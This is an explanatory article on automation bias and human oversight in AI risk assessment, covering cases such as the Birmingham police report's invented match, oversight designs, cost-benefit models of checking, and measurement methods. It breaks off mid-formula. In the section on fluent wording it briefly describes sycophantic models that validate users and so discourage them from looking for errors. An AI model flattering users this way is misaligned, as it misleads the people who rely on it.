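# Human factors and automation bias in the assessment of AI risk

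## People as part of the system whose risk is assessed

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, limits, tools and working conditions affect the performance of a system they are part of. The field developed around cockpits and control rooms. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems in serious use have a person using or supervising them, such as a doctor who reads the suggested diagnosis or a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road. The harm such a system does depends partly on what that person does with its output, so anyone who assesses its risk has to estimate the person's behaviour as well as the machine's. The best-known difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong.

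In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group a report on an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group had already advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets and was about to reconsider after public criticism. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, gives a preliminary account of how the error occurred. One interviewee told the inspectors that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that a model has made up. The chief constable had denied any use of AI. The force's most senior level apparently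 approved the report, although some of its material had bypassed the force's own intelligence staff.

The invented match is a clear example of a wrong output that people passed along until it carried a senior officer's authority. Its importance is easy to overstate, however. The group had made its original decision eight days before the report arrived, and Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies, all about disorder in Amsterdam, without attributing any of them to AI.

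A test of Copilot alone could have measured how often it invents facts when someone asks about past fixtures, but not whether an officer would paste the answer into a report, or whether a commander would take about a minute to look up the fixture before approving the report. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the committee that had questioned the force called it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information. The same speaker said that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, so even a careful assessment of its approved tools would have missed Copilot.

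Face recognition tests have the same gap, which the testers acknowledge. NIST, the US standards institute, tests algorithms that search a database of faces. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the algorithm often ranks the right person first but with a similarity score so weak that true and false matches look alike, and "human adjudication becomes necessary". NIST's formula for the rate of missed identifications includes the number of people in the database, the number of candidates examined and the score threshold, but not the examiner's skill.

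In a Kentucky lawsuit, Alain Vizcay Osorio accuses a detective of relying solely on a face recognition match to identify him as a cheque fraudster, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The complaint states that the police department's policy treated a match only as a lead. The case is at an early stage, but if the allegations are true, the policy called for a human check that did not happen.

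### What the terms mean

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine output, as the police did with the West Ham match. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed in a brain scan because the software highlighted nothing there. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses this division and adds that in severe cases people favour the system's recommendation even when they have contradictory evidence in front of them. In one of its examples, which involves no AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty.

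Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well. It overlaps with automation bias, but it describes how someone monitors the machine. If the machine never fails, complacency can go on for years without consequence, so it is hard to detect from outcomes.

People also err through under-reliance, which the older literature calls disuse. They ignore or reject output that is right, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a frequent cause. Where the machine is right more often than the person, each needless override adds risk, even though distrust can look cautious. Kahn and colleagues describe a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

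Not every human failure around an AI system fits under these headings. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary in his medical record falsely said he had diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. According to an NHS representative, whose explanation Patient Safety Learning reproduces, the staff member who checked the summary noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. On that account, the reviewer did not trust the AI too much, so this was not automation bias. An assessor who asked only whether a reviewer would notice the mistake would have correctly answered yes but still misjudged the risk, because interruptions and saving errors are also human factors.

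### Three ways to put a person in charge

Laws and company policies often call for human oversight, meaning that people monitor an AI system and can disregard, override, reverse or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A signature on a form does not meet this standard unless the person signing sometimes stops something that should not go ahead.

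In the most familiar arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. This is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop". The reviewer has a chance to prevent every harm, but must check a long run of mostly correct outputs. The typical failure is a commission error, in which the reviewer approves an incorrect output.

In other cases, such as driver assistance, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes. That person has to notice a rare event quickly after long stretches in which nothing has gone wrong. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla's president at the time had tested the system in the weeks before the crash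 and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was immersed in emails or calls. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

Organisations can also review results afterwards. For example, a senior radiologist might audit a batch of past diagnoses, or a developer might check weeks of outputs for signs that accuracy is drifting. These reviews come too late to help a patient whose scan the software misread, but they can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as worse results for one group of people. Gaube and colleagues recommend that organisations combine this slower oversight with real-time correction of individual outputs, and add compliance officers to enforce regulations and contracts.

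Knowing that a human approves each decision is not enough to judge how well the oversight works, because the reviewer might have ten minutes per case or only ten seconds.

### From hazard to harm

In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, risk combines the probability of harm and its severity. The draft builds on product safety practice, which breaks the path to harm into steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk scenario is, roughly, the course of events that leads from a hazard to a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard and harm may follow.

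In the Birmingham case, the hazard is an assistant that can state falsehoods fluently. In the risk scenario, an officer searches for past fixtures, the assistant invents one, and the officer puts it in a report that a superior approves, so people carry out every step except the invention. The hazardous situation begins when the advisory group reconsiders a ban with the false statement in front of it. The harm would be that supporters are excluded without justification, or that trust is lost once the error comes out.

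For a system whose outputs a person reviews, the probability side can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(reviewer lets it through) × P(harm follows)

Each factor is conditional on the events before it. The middle one is the reviewer's miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. In an example with invented numbers, a model is wrong in 2% of cases, or 20 in every 1,000. If the reviewer misses a tenth of these errors, 2 get through; if the reviewer misses four fifths, 16 do. The model's score on any test that leaves out the reviewer is the same in both situations, because the model is the same. The formula also overstates the benefit of review, because it ignores the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong.

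The CEN-CENELEC draft asks providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own name, to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. The term covers use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour, whether deliberate or not. It fits a driver who watches a film better than a reviewer who approves everything in four seconds, because the provider intended the reviewer to approve outputs. An assessor who looks for over-reliance only under misuse could easily miss cases like the reviewer's.

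### People as a source of error, as a safeguard and as assessors

People add their own errors to the system when they ask the wrong question, paste an answer where it does not belong, or overrule a correct output. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, so adding a reviewer does not automatically lower the risk.

The same people also appear in the assessment as a safeguard. A provider finds that its system sometimes errs, adds a human reviewer, and records a lower residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards). Whether the lower figure is justified depends on the share of errors the reviewer misses, which often nobody has measured. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be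 one in which the overseer has the responsibility but no real power to prevent harm, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

The third role, that of the assessor, is easier to overlook because assessors write the assessment themselves. They decide which scenarios to consider and guess how often reviewers will fail. The Birmingham report was itself a risk assessment, of a football match, and Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already expects, had shaped both its content and its strength. The force had consulted Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters but apparently no force in the other countries where the club had played more recently. Assessors of AI systems face similar temptations. A provider that wants to release a product has a strong incentive to write that a trained operator will catch the errors. The CEN-CENELEC draft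 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level, which leaves much to the provider's judgement.

### From control rooms to the International AI Safety Report

Most of these ideas are older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* dealt mainly with industrial processes. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then expect the same operator to step in when the automation fails, at the hardest moment and with little practice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) places the paper at the start of a line of research on how automation erodes people's ability to catch what the machine misses.

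In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automated aids in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits Mosier with introducing the concept. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result, so part of the blame shifts from the operator to them. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so being qualified does not make a reviewer immune. By then the subject was spreading into medicine. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name in its article on human oversight, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) documents.

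The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), synthesises research with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Automation bias comes under systemic risks, in a chapter on human autonomy that also covers AI companions and the decline of critical thinking. According to the report, over-reliance discourages people from thinking and verifying for themselves, and so weakens their capacity to form and act on their own judgements. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The chapter also describes a loss of skill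 of the kind Bainbridge wrote about. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

Treating automation bias as a threat to autonomy makes sense if the worry is what AI does to its users over the years, but it is awkward for someone assessing a particular product. Bengio and colleagues cover wrong outputs in their report's chapter on malfunctions and the failure to catch them in its chapter on autonomy, while the risk to a patient or a suspect comes from the two together. They do mention the connection, noting that some researchers fear weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they consider such society-wide effects highly speculative for now. They say much more firmly that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in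 the real world, and that understanding its risk requires examining actual deployments, including how different users interact with it.

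## Why people accept wrong output from a machine

A reviewer's miss rate changes with the workload, the machine's record, the effort a check takes and who bears the consequences of a mistake. An assessor who understands these causes can at least predict whether a particular workplace will raise or lower it.

### Attention and learned trust

Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) centres on attention. Reviewing earlier experiments, they found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators attend to the tasks that will visibly go wrong without them and neglect the one that seems to run by itself. This easily explains omission errors, because nobody was watching the automated task. They argue that commission errors depend on similar processes,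 because a person can have contradictory evidence on the screen and fail to take it in. Bainbridge had noted something similar about control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where operators who had to keep a log could copy down readings without registering them.

Having too little to do is also a problem. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) add that automation bias also occurs in people with only one task if verifying the output is demanding enough. Removing a reviewer's other duties will therefore help less than one might hope.

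People trust a machine more after a run of correct outputs. This is sound reasoning if the next case resembles the earlier ones. But software that has read a thousand ordinary scans correctly may misread an unusual one, and the radiologist will have no reason to feel less confident than before.

People also trust AI systems they have not yet tested because of their experience with others. Romeo and Conti describe work by Duan and others in which users applied what they had learned about one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. Kahn and colleagues cite a similar finding about cars, in which drivers who first used a more capable system placed the same level of trust in other, possibly weaker ones. In an experiment by Nourani and others with 116 participants, those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its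 weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. A sales demonstration that shows only successes is therefore a poor introduction for future reviewers. Seeing a system fail makes people more vigilant, though the effect fades.

### Workload and time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, even though accepting its ready answer saves time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half of the patches had a time limit. The limit did not make the experts abandon correct judgements for wrong AI estimates more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth than without the limit. Of two earlier studies cited in the paper, one found more dependence on automation under time pressure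 and the other found less.

Cao and others separated two kinds of time pressure in an experiment with 40 participants, which Romeo and Conti include in their review. The AI's suggestion had more influence when participants had less time to decide after seeing it. More time with the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement. In a spatial reasoning task, participants resisted the suggestions better even when rushed. An assessor who lists "time pressure" as a risk factor should therefore say which part of the task is short of time.

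### First suggestions and fluent wording

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It can affect even an operator who checks conscientiously, because the checking starts from the machine's answer. In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier figure did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Agudo and others asked participants to assess a defendant's guilt and found that those who saw the AI's view before forming their own were significantly more likely to go along with its errors.

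Letting people decide before they see the AI's answer is the obvious remedy, but Cabitza and others found two new problems when they tried it with doctors. Some doctors clung to their initial diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much afterwards because it had agreed with them. In that study, showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but also made wrong advice more harmful. Seeing the AI's answer first moves people towards the truth whenever the AI is right, so a strong influence on their judgment is not in itself proof of bias.

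Fluent wording makes an answer look as if somebody had already checked it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users mistake a fluent style or the mere presence of citations for a sign of accuracy. This shortcut has some merit with human authors, who usually need to know a subject to write smoothly and specifically about it. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. The invented West Ham match came with an opponent and a date, details that people normally look up.

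The same source describes experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Passing tests is better evidence than good prose, but tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to check for. Users also trust sycophantic models more than less flattering ones. Sycophantic models validate users more often than other people would, and a user who has just been agreed with has little reason to look for mistakes.

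### Responsibility that feels shared

People sometimes make less effort in a group because they expect others to cover for them, and an operator may come to treat the machine as another member of the group. There is little evidence for this explanation. If it mattered a great deal, reminding people of their responsibility should help. Kupfer and others tested this with 93 participants who selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly participants checked, but telling them that the system could make errors did.

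Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy for automation bias. Their evidence, one modest experiment and an earlier review, is thin for that conclusion, especially as a reminder in a study is much weaker than the prospect of losing one's job. Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the conditions with which automation bias appears to vary. Still, a policy document stating that the reviewer remains responsible does not justify lowering a risk estimate.

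### When skipping the check is rational

Checks take time and most of them find nothing, so an operator who skips one isn't necessarily careless or gullible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments from 2023 in which Vasconcelos and others varied the effort and benefits of checking. People accepted fewer wrong AI answers when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The large labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite is consistent with these results.

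The reasoning fits in one line. A check is worth making when

p × L × c > k

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss from an error that gets through, c is the chance that the check catches the error, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose that an AI tool is wrong in 1% of cases, an error takes the operator 200 minutes to repair, and a five-minute check catches 60% of errors. Each check then saves an expected 0.01 × 200 × 0.6 = 1.2 minutes of repair work but takes 5 minutes. Over 1,000 cases, an operator who never checks saves 5,000 minutes of checking and spends 1,200 minutes repairing the 6 errors that checking would have caught. With the other numbers unchanged, checking saves time overall only if it takes less than 72 seconds, the error rate exceeds about 4.2%, or an error takes more than about 833 minutes to repair.

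If the error also harms a patient, and that harm is valued at 10,000 minutes, the expected gain from the check rises to 61.2 minutes, about twelve times as long as the check takes. But the operator's own share of the loss is still 200 minutes, so for a purely selfish operator the check is still not worth making. The gap between the operator's loss and the other person's can be even wider when a job applicant is wrongly rejected, because the recruiter may never find out about the mistake. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies have weaker incentives to reduce harms that fall on third parties. An assessor needs the patient's loss to judge whether the check should happen, and the operator's loss to help predict whether it will.

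Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related result for people who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. A rational person accepts when

P(AI correct) ≥ P(person correct) − effort / (reward + penalty)

In a simple model, a correct decision earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and the effort of solving the problem is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time then does just as well by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the stakes are ten times as high and the effort is the same, the AI can be only one percentage point less accurate than the person before solving the problem becomes the better choice. The person in this model knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so people can over-rely on an AI without overestimating its accuracy.

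Holstein and colleagues varied the bonuses paid to 180 participants who classified distorted images with help from an AI. A bonus for solving cases independently, offered only where the AI had low confidence, reduced over-reliance and improved the combined results of the participants and the AI. A flat bonus for every correct independent answer encouraged people to pursue the bonus even when doing so made performance worse.

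In practice, operators have to estimate the error rate, and learned trust makes them underestimate it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) contains a mathematical model of checking time in which one worker believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value. To a manager timing the work, this worker would appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but the worker loses 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted.

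Better AI further weakens the incentive to check. If the error rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the five-minute check is worth about seven seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Greater accuracy can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if the reviewer stops checking. If errors become ten times rarer and the miss rate rises from 40% to 100%, that number falls by three quarters. But a larger volume of work can reverse such gains. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

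The argument that people skip checks to save time and effort explains a good deal, but it treats every skipped check as a decision. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, their time and their confidence in the AI, and they saw less value in further checks after repeated success. But some of their accounts suggest that people can become less careful without noticing at the time, which fits the attentional explanation better.

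### Bainbridge's ironies

The chance of catching an error, c, also depends on the operator's skill, and Bainbridge argued that automation weakens this skill. An experienced process operator brings a plant's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. If the output then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy.

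Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and build knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first generation of operators to monitor automated systems was relying on skills gained from manual control, which later generations would not have. Operators who take over suddenly also lack a current picture of the process. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

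Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this checking "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the related point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

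The argument is strongest for fast industrial processes. It is weaker for the many AI outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a claim that a football match took place. It applies much better to radiologists and programmers, whose ability to spot subtle mistakes comes from doing the work. If losing this skill lowers the catch rate in the earlier example from 60% to 30%, the gain from checking halves to 0.6 minutes, so the operator has even less reason to check. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

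### Is over-trust the cause?

Romeo and Conti accept that trust is one of the main causes of automation bias but deny that it is sufficient. Their best evidence is a 2021 experiment in which radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In another of the 35 studies they reviewed, with 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. They point to workload, task complexity, the order in which people see advice, and expertise as other factors.

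Three of the studies found no automation bias. Their experts tended to accept recommendations that matched their prior judgement and to doubt the rest, which is confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that this cannot explain why some people follow wrong advice despite their stated reluctance. Both biases probably occur, and the difference matters to an assessor because a reviewer with confirmation bias will catch surprising errors but miss those that fit expectations.

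The review is less convincing on risk, which Romeo and Conti do not consider a significant factor. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Vasconcelos and others, and it relies on a single study of 40 people and evidence that consumers over-rely on algorithms even for trivial choices. Perhaps a danger that participants only read about matters less to them than a loss they would bear themselves. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, so their review provides little evidence on whether the two have different causes, and they concede that their search missed several relevant studies. Their argument that trust alone is not enough seems solid, but the relative importance of the other causes remains unclear.

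### When people reject correct output

Many people give advice too little weight rather than too much. Research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards outside advice, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. This could be called moderate anchoring, but it was also about the right amount if the AI was roughly as good as the doctors.

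How much people know about AI affects whether they rely on it too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft and gave them advice from an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to relying on it appropriately. An early error may leave experts in the subject matter, in particular, with a lasting distrust of the system.

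Under-reliance causes problems even when the operators are competent. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

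## How automation bias is measured

Ordinary work rarely shows how often a reviewer accepts wrong output, because an error that nobody notices leaves no record. Researchers therefore give people a task with help from an AI system, make some of the system's answers wrong, and count how often people accept them. They also need to compare these results with those of people who handled the same cases without the wrong answers, since people would have made some of the mistakes anyway.

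### The planted-error experiment

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the registered plan for a fairly typical trial with doctors. Each doctor works through six written patient cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 25 doctors, three of the six recommendations contain deliberate mistakes. Another 25 get the same cases, but with no deliberate mistakes in the recommendations. A computer assigns the doctors to the groups at random, and the reviewers who score the answers do not know which group a doctor was in. Lower scores in the group with the deliberate mistakes would indicate automation bias.

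The choice of control group affects what the result means. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. A trial like this one, whose control group also has AI advice, would find a gap of 30 points. Of these, 15 are harm compared with having no AI, and 15 are the benefit the doctors would have gained from correct advice.

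Some studies compare each person's judgements with and without AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists judged the same images first without AI and then with it, so differences in skill between participants cancel out. But experts sometimes change their judgements when they repeat a task, and the study had no control group that repeated it without AI. Some of the reversals counted as automation bias may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency.

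A quicker method is to ask for an answer, show the AI's advice and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a procedure of this kind. It records which judgements changed. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people who give one may stick to it. The two-step test therefore measures a different task from the one people do in workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

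Planting a convincing error can be difficult. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test they are developing of how well people work with AI. They instructed a current model to state a falsehood about the test materials, and it refused in all five attempts, sometimes with an explanation that would have revealed the error. They now use a program to insert errors after the model has replied. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that candidates cannot succeed by objecting to everything that looks odd.

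### What to count

The same data can yield very different figures for automation bias. In an invented example, a reviewer decides whether each of 1,000 scans shows a bleed, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The AI is wrong on 100 scans. Alone, the reviewer is right on 70 of those 100 and on 720 of the other 900.

After seeing the AI's wrong answers, the reviewer abandons 28 of the 70 correct judgements. The 30 wrong judgements stay wrong because the AI confirmed them. Where the AI is right, the reviewer corrects 126 of 180 mistakes and leaves the other 54 unchanged.

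| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 58 of 100 wrong outputs accepted | 58% |
| Error rate with wrong advice minus error rate with no advice | 58% − 30% | 28 points |
| Correct judgements changed to wrong ones, out of those that met wrong advice | 28 of 70 | 40% |
| The same changes, out of all cases | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |
| False override rate | 54 of 900 correct outputs rejected | 6% |
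| Agreement rate | 904 of 1,000 final answers match the AI's | 90.4% |

This reviewer's automation bias could accurately be reported as 2.8% or as 40%, depending on the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports about 7%, which is 38 reversals out of all 560 assessments. The figure would be higher if the denominator included only correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice, so the 7% is not a miss rate.

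Risk estimates should use the miss rate, since all 58 errors harm patients. The 28-point difference is a better measure of how the AI affected the reviewer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway. They leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

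That leaves two measures of appropriate reliance, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives explicit formulas. In words:

Relative AI reliance = mistakes corrected by following the AI ÷ all mistakes that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all correct answers that met wrong advice

The reviewer in the example scores 70% (126/180) on relative AI reliance and 60% (42/70) on relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies took this approach, while ten others counted every accepted wrong output as over-reliance. On the example data, the first approach would give an over-reliance rate of 40% and the second would give 58%.

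Omission errors need a separate test, in which the machine fails to flag a real problem. The omission rate is the share of unflagged problems that the operator also misses. If radiologists miss 14 of 40 bleeds that the software failed to highlight, their omission rate is 35%. If a control group without the software misses 6 of the same 40, or 15%, the software accounts for the 20-point difference. Many experiments don't include this test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, acknowledges that its design measures only commission errors.

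When the output is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, then changes the estimate to 50% after the AI suggests 60%, has a weight of advice of 0.5 because the estimate moved halfway to the AI's. The measure is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the pathologist's first estimate. It also doesn't account for whether the AI was right, so it needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

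### Why agreement, overrides and trust are poor substitutes

Organisations often know only how frequently their staff accept or override an AI's output. These figures are easy to collect because nobody has to establish the right answer, but they don't measure whether staff override the wrong outputs or the correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows it in 7 of 10. The agreement rate is 70% whichever outputs the person overrides. If the three overrides fall on the three wrong outputs, every final decision is correct, but if they fall on correct outputs, only four of the ten decisions are.

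Comparing the acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy doesn't solve the problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several standards by which researchers call reliance excessive. One is that people accept more output than the system gets right. The reviewer of the 1,000 scans exceeds that standard by only 0.4 percentage points, accepting 90.4% of the output of a system that is 90% accurate. Another is that people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. The reviewer accepts 94% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones, so reliance is not excessive by this standard, even though more than half of the AI's errors get through.

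Questionnaires about trust measure the risk less directly, because people sometimes follow advice that they rate poorly, as the radiologists in the 2021 experiment did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect correlation would not help much in measuring automation bias, because following the AI is sometimes right.

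Checklists have a similar weakness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine an auditor checking that the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI and that a stop button exists. The auditor could tick both items even if the overseer missed every error.

Records of what people check are more useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether users open the cited sources, since people who rely heavily on an AI and rarely verify its answers may be over-relying even when the usual measures look fine. For example, a reviewer who never looked at the evidence would score perfectly if the AI happened to be right throughout the test.

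### Separating discernment from suspicion

A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Peh and colleagues warn that a test that counts only the errors caught will therefore give suspicious reviewers better scores. Considering both the miss rate and the false override rate is better, but if one falls while the other rises, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer has improved.

Signal detection theory was developed for this problem. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, that wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Two numbers describe the reviewer:

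d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, which is one minus the miss rate. F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. If every flag leads to an override, F is the false override rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d' means the reviewer separates wrong from correct outputs better. A higher c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging an output.

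Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why the percentage of correct answers can mislead. In a memory test, one person recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their average accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet d', the theory's measure of how well a person distinguishes old faces from new, is about 2 for both. According to the theory, their memories are equally good, but the second person is much more willing to say that a face is familiar.

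The next example compares a reviewer of AI output before and after a warning that the system makes mistakes. The last two columns assume 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | H | F | d' | c | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 12 | 49 |
| After the warning | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 8 | 147 |

The fall in the miss rate from 60% to 40% is misleading on its own, because d' did not rise. The reviewer became more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct outputs. With the original d', a reviewer who flagged 15% of correct outputs should have caught about 64% of the errors rather than 60%.

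The warning may still be worthwhile. It catches 4 more errors at the price of 98 more false alarms, or about 25 for each error. That is a good bargain if a missed error can kill someone and a false alarm costs a second look. It is a bad one if the reviewer throws out correct diagnoses. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold:

β* = [P(correct output) / P(wrong output)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

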